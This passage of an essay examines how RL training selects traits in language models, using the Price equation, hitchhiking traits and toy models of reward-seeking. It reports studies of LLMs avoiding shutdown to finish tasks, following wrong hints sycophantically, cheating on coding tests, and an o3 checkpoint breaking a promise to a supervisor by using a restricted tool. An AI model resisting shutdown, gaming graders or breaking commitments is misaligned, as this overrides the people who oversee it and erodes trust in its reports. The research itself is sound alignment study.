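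None of this confirms the theorems. An LLM with a maths problem to finish has a reason to keep the computer running, regardless of what most other goals would favour. It may also have learned in training to get past whatever blocks a task. The same LLM behaved very differently when the wording of its instructions changed, and nothing in the theorems corresponds to wording.

An LLM that always accepted shutdown wouldn't refute the theorems either. In the simplest case, they allow a quarter of the permutations to favour shutdown, and training could easily have produced one of those goals. Thirteen LLMs trained on similar data by a few companies also don't provide a random sample of goals.

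Researchers could test whether counting end states predicts how often agents avoid shutdown. They could train many small agents that differ only in their random starting parameters, then put them in an unfamiliar situation with one way to shut down and three ways to carry on. They could then repeat the test with shutdown divided into six visibly different end states. If the goals that training leaves open are spread evenly over end states, the share of agents that avoid shutdown should fall from about three quarters to about one third. If the share stayed the same, the number of end states wouldn't be the reason agents avoid shutdown.

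## Mathematical models of which traits spread in reinforcement learning

The power-seeking theorems count the goals a system might have, and they predict behaviour only if training is about equally likely to produce each goal. Some researchers instead model training itself and ask which of a system's habits become more common as it learns from rewards. Their models describe how selection happens, while most selection theorems specify only the criterion for selection. Biologists had already worked out the basic mathematics for natural selection.

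### The Price equation

Suppose we measure a trait in every member of a population, such as the length of each bird's tail. Let z be a member's trait and w its fitness, meaning how many offspring it has. Let Δz be the difference between its offspring's average trait and its own. In the early 1970s, George Price published an equation for how the population's average trait changes in one generation:

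change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here w̄ is the average fitness, and E means an average over the population. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of w × z minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when members with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. The second term, called transmission, accounts for differences between parents and their offspring.

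Suppose a population has two equally common types, with fitness w of 1.2 and 0.8. If z is 1 for the first type and 0 for the second, the average of z is the first type's share of the population. The average fitness is 1. The average of w × z is ½ × 1.2 = 0.6, and the product of the averages is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.1. If offspring are always the same type as their parents, the first type's share rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If a tenth of the first type's offspring belong to the second type instead, the transmission term is ½ × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.06, and the share rises only to 0.54.

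In the proof, each member counts once for each of its offspring, so the new average is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the old average and rearranging gives the equation. The proof uses only the definitions of the terms, so the equation holds for any population and no observation could refute it.

### What an identity can explain

Samir Okasha and other philosophers of biology have debated how much an identity like the Price equation can explain. One difficulty is that it describes a change only after we know how many offspring each individual had. In the example, if the two types keep their fitness of 1.2 and 0.8, the first type's share rises again, from 0.6 to 0.69. But suppose the first type does well only while it is no more common than the second, and the two values now swap. Its share then falls back to 0.5. The Price equation holds in both cases, so we can't use it to predict which will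 happen.

The equation also doesn't distinguish causes from coincidences. If the two types were equally good at surviving and a storm happened to kill more of the second, the covariance would still be 0.1.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) illustrates this gap with the long-tailed widowbird, whose males have tail feathers about half a metre long. The paper treats the long tail as a trait that correlates with fitness without causing it. But in the experiment it cites, Malte Andersson trimmed some males' tails and glued the feathers onto others, and the males with lengthened tails mated more. That suggests the tails do help, at least with mating. Finding out required an experiment, because the covariance between tail length and offspring would be the same if females were choosing males for something else.

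Their other example is more convincing. Starting in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. A breeder who knew the Price equation could not have predicted the ears from it, but she would have known to measure traits that varied together with tameness, because any of them could spread. The identity is useful as a guide to what to measure. To explain a change, we also need to know why the trait and fitness vary together, and to predict a change, we need a reason to think that they will continue to.

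### Applying the equation to language models

Soubki and colleagues derive the same equation for reinforcement learning (RL) on LLMs, where training makes well-rewarded responses more likely. Each member of their population is a prompt paired with a response. In place of fitness, each pair has a weight, which is its probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average weight is always 1, so the equation doesn't need to divide by it.

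Suppose an LLM answers a question politely half the time, and after one update does so 60% of the time. The weight of a polite answer is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and the weight of any other answer is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The covariance between weight and politeness is 0.1, which equals the increase in the probability of a polite answer. We needed the new probabilities to calculate the weights, but we didn't need to know what the reward was for.

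Soubki and colleagues call a trait a *hitchhiker* if the reward doesn't explicitly target it and its covariance with the weights, averaged over a training run, isn't zero. When a response's score for the trait never changes, those covariances add up to the total change in the trait. So any trait of an LLM's responses that the reward doesn't explicitly target counts as a hitchhiker if it becomes more or less common. Calling it one adds little to the observation that it changed. The claim that such traits spread because they go along with what earns reward, however, could be false.

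In one of their experiments, a 0.5-billion-parameter LLM learned to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from "another person", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In different runs, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave the trained LLMs wrong hints and checked how much more often the models chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it.

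| How often training hints were right | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| 10% or 25% | 0 of 3 in each condition |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The covariances accounted for the change in sycophancy to within 0.016 in every condition, averaged over runs. Since an identity has to hold, this close match only confirms that the researchers sampled enough responses and calculated the weights correctly. The table is more informative because it shows that LLMs learned to follow hints only when doing so was better than guessing, which with four options means that the hints were right more than a quarter of the time. Unlike a fox's floppy ears, then, following a hint was itself a way to earn reward.

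The runs with equally accurate hints also ended differently, though they began with the same LLM. The Price equation fits both outcomes but can't be used to predict which will occur. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates one possible cause, "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a strategy with a small early lead keeps extending it.

Another experiment comes closer to a prediction. Before training an LLM on arithmetic word problems, Soubki and colleagues picked 15 features of its internal activity using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into thousands of separate features. Five were more active when the LLM answered correctly, five were less active, and five showed no relation to correctness. Over 20 updates, the first group generally became more active, the second became less active, and the third stayed about the same. Because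 the researchers measured the correlations before the first update, the result could have been different. But most of the change happened by the third to fifth update, while the LLM's answers kept improving after that, so the initial correlations predicted the direction of the change but not its size.

To get this result, they also had to remove the transmission term, which they did by training only the layers above the one they were measuring. The same response therefore always produced the same activity in the measured layer. In ordinary training, all the layers may change, and a feature can come to represent something different. Freezing the lower layers is a reasonable Galilean assumption for studying selection, but an auditor watching a full training run would have to check that the features still represented the same things.

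Soubki and colleagues describe their equation as a form of accounting. They write that forecasting a training run would require a "closure", an additional assumption that determines the next update's covariances from what we can measure now.

### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, aims to explain why some traits become more common during RL. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures on a trait, and tests it empirically in different training pipelines. The researchers want to replace the qualitative arguments that dominate the subject with quantitative ones. If a decomposition only divides an observed change into parts, the parts add up by definition, as in the Price equation, so checking their sum cannot show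 that the framework is wrong. But the framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward, and this prediction could be false.

An *environment* here is one kind of training task together with its *grader*, the automated process that scores the system's responses. A system could learn a separate skill for each kind of task, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards, which helps in every environment. If both strategies always succeed in an environment, the reward there favors neither. Soubki and colleagues used a training method that compares several responses to the same prompt, and it doesn't change the system when every response gets the same reward. Any advantage for the general strategy must therefore come from what it gains in other environments.

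A small example with invented figures illustrates the idea, though it doesn't reproduce the framework's mathematics. A system trains for 1,000 updates, divided equally among some number of environments. Each update reinforces both reward-seeking and the local skill for that environment. A strategy's strength is its starting strength multiplied by the number of updates that reinforced it. The starting strength is 1 for each local skill and 0.01 for reward-seeking.

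| Number of environments | Strength of each local skill | Strength of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

Reward-seeking overtakes the local skills once there are more than 100 environments. If it had started ten times weaker, it would have needed ten times as many environments. The blog post *Physics of RL* reports a similar trade-off in a toy model, where enough variety can make up for a low initial probability of reward-seeking. There, as in this example, the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

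The result depends on how well each strategy carries over from one environment to another. A commenter on *Physics of RL* observed that reward-seeking is the easier path only if it transfers better than the system can learn local skills. In the example, if 5% of the practice in each local skill also helps in every other environment, each local skill has a strength of at least 50 however many environments there are, and reward-seeking never catches up. Any transfer above 1% is enough to produce this result.

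But that 1% depends on how strength grows. If each update multiplied a strategy's strength by 1.02, then with only two environments, reward-seeking would be about 200 times as strong as the local skills, and more than half of each local skill would have to carry over to keep reward-seeking from overtaking them. Under both growth rules, variety helps reward-seeking when local skills don't transfer, but the amount of transfer needed to stop it differs enormously.

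We can sort the example's assumptions as we did those about the warehouse robot.

| Assumption | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Practising reward-seeking in one environment strengthens it in the others | Substantial | Without this, variety gives it no advantage |
| Local skills help only in their own environment | Galilean for showing the effect, substantial for a forecast | Real skills overlap, and a little overlap can reverse the result |
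| Reward-seeking succeeds as often as the local skill | Galilean | A flawed grader would favour reward-seeking, and one that is hard to predict would favour the skill |
| Every update reinforces both strategies | Chosen for tractability | A system that rarely tries reward-seeking may master the local skill first |
| Strength grows in proportion to practice | Chosen for tractability | The direction survives a different rule, but the threshold doesn't |

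Even if a general strategy wins, it may not be reward-seeking. Another commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably also generalises well, and it isn't reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several related motivations just as seriously. The mathematics favours whichever trait transfers best from the lowest starting disadvantage, but experiments are needed to identify that trait.

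### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

It is hard to observe whether a system is seeking reward, because a system that does what its developers want and one that does what its grader rewards behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of system by changing what an LLM believes, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026).

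In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of the same LLM on different sets of invented academic papers, news articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary for-loops. The second copy's documents implied the reverse. Both copies then wrote code. The *grader gap* is how much more often the first copy used list comprehensions than the second. It is positive if the LLM's code follows what graders reward more than what the leadership prefers, negative if it does the opposite, and zero if both influence it equally.

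The result would be ambiguous with only one belief and one copy. An LLM that learns that graders like list comprehensions might use them because it assumes users like them too, or because the documents mentioned them so often. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable LLM might recognise the statement as a test.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single RL run that trained capabilities and included no safety training. In the full paper, they report that the grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three matters of style, tended to grow during the run. When the documents instead described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, such as users and the leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

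A gap could grow because the grader gained influence or because its rival lost some. The comparisons without the grader don't fully settle which happened, since users and the leadership could have lost influence equally. But one of the authorities was a fictional EU regulation that the researchers included because an LLM would have little reason to care about it. The other two had about as much influence as the regulation throughout, so they probably had little influence to lose.

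The researchers then tested a more important choice than the one about loops. The LLM had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
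| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each condition, the leadership supposedly wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version broke its promise about as often under the first belief as it had before reading any of the documents. So its honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader, and it might have appeared honest in a test that it believed was testing honesty.

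To check the measurement, the researchers applied it to LLMs whose dispositions they knew more about. Redwood Research had trained two LLMs to cheat on coding tests. The forum version of *Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports a grader gap of 86 points for one of them, compared with 33 for the same LLM without that training. For the other, which had a weaker tendency to cheat, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Højmark and colleagues also trained three LLMs to please the user, the grader or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time, but the gaps were smaller for the LLM trained to please users. They attribute this to that LLM's training, and give some independent evidence that it had learned its disposition less reliably than the other two. That explanation seems fair, but it means the method's clearest successes were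 on LLMs with strong dispositions.

### Agreement and tests

Højmark and colleagues expect more RL to increase reward-seeking, because tracking the grader scores well across many environments. Their results fit both that explanation and van der Weij and colleagues' prediction. But they don't test the prediction, which concerns more varied training with the same amount of computation, whereas a later version of o3 simply had more training. In the example with ten environments, reward-seeking is a tenth as strong as each local skill after both 1,000 and 10,000 updates. If each update multiplied strengths instead, further training would favour reward-seeking. The rising grader gap is therefore better evidence about how strategies grow than about whether variety matters.

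The gap could also have grown for reasons unrelated to variety. A commenter on the forum version suggested that LLMs already have concepts of tests and evaluators from human text, and that RL tasks with unusually obvious grading, such as visible unit tests, reinforce those concepts. A modest number of such tasks might have been enough to widen the gap.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open LLM whose developers released versions from before and after RL. The effect did not appear. This counts against the simple claim that RL makes any LLM a reward-seeker. It counts against the prediction about variety only if Olmo's training was varied enough for the mathematical model to imply an effect. Anyone who defends the prediction by saying the training wasn't varied enough should be able to state how much variety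 would be enough. Otherwise, they could count every positive result as support for the mathematical model and dismiss every negative one.

A direct test would train several copies of one LLM from the same starting point, with the same amount of computation, on 10, 100 or 1,000 environments and compare their grader gaps. The environments would need equally visible and reliable graders, because otherwise the larger sets might contain more tasks that are easy to cheat on. If the gap stayed flat or shrank as variety increased, the prediction would be wrong for that kind of training, though the Price equation would still hold at every update.

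Researchers could also measure the transfer that the argument relies on by training an LLM in one environment and seeing how much its performance and its grader gap change in others it hasn't practised. Making these two measurements before the larger experiment would supply part of the closure that Soubki and colleagues describe. The mathematical model would then have to predict how many environments it takes for reward-seeking to overtake the local skills, and the larger experiment could show that number to be wrong.
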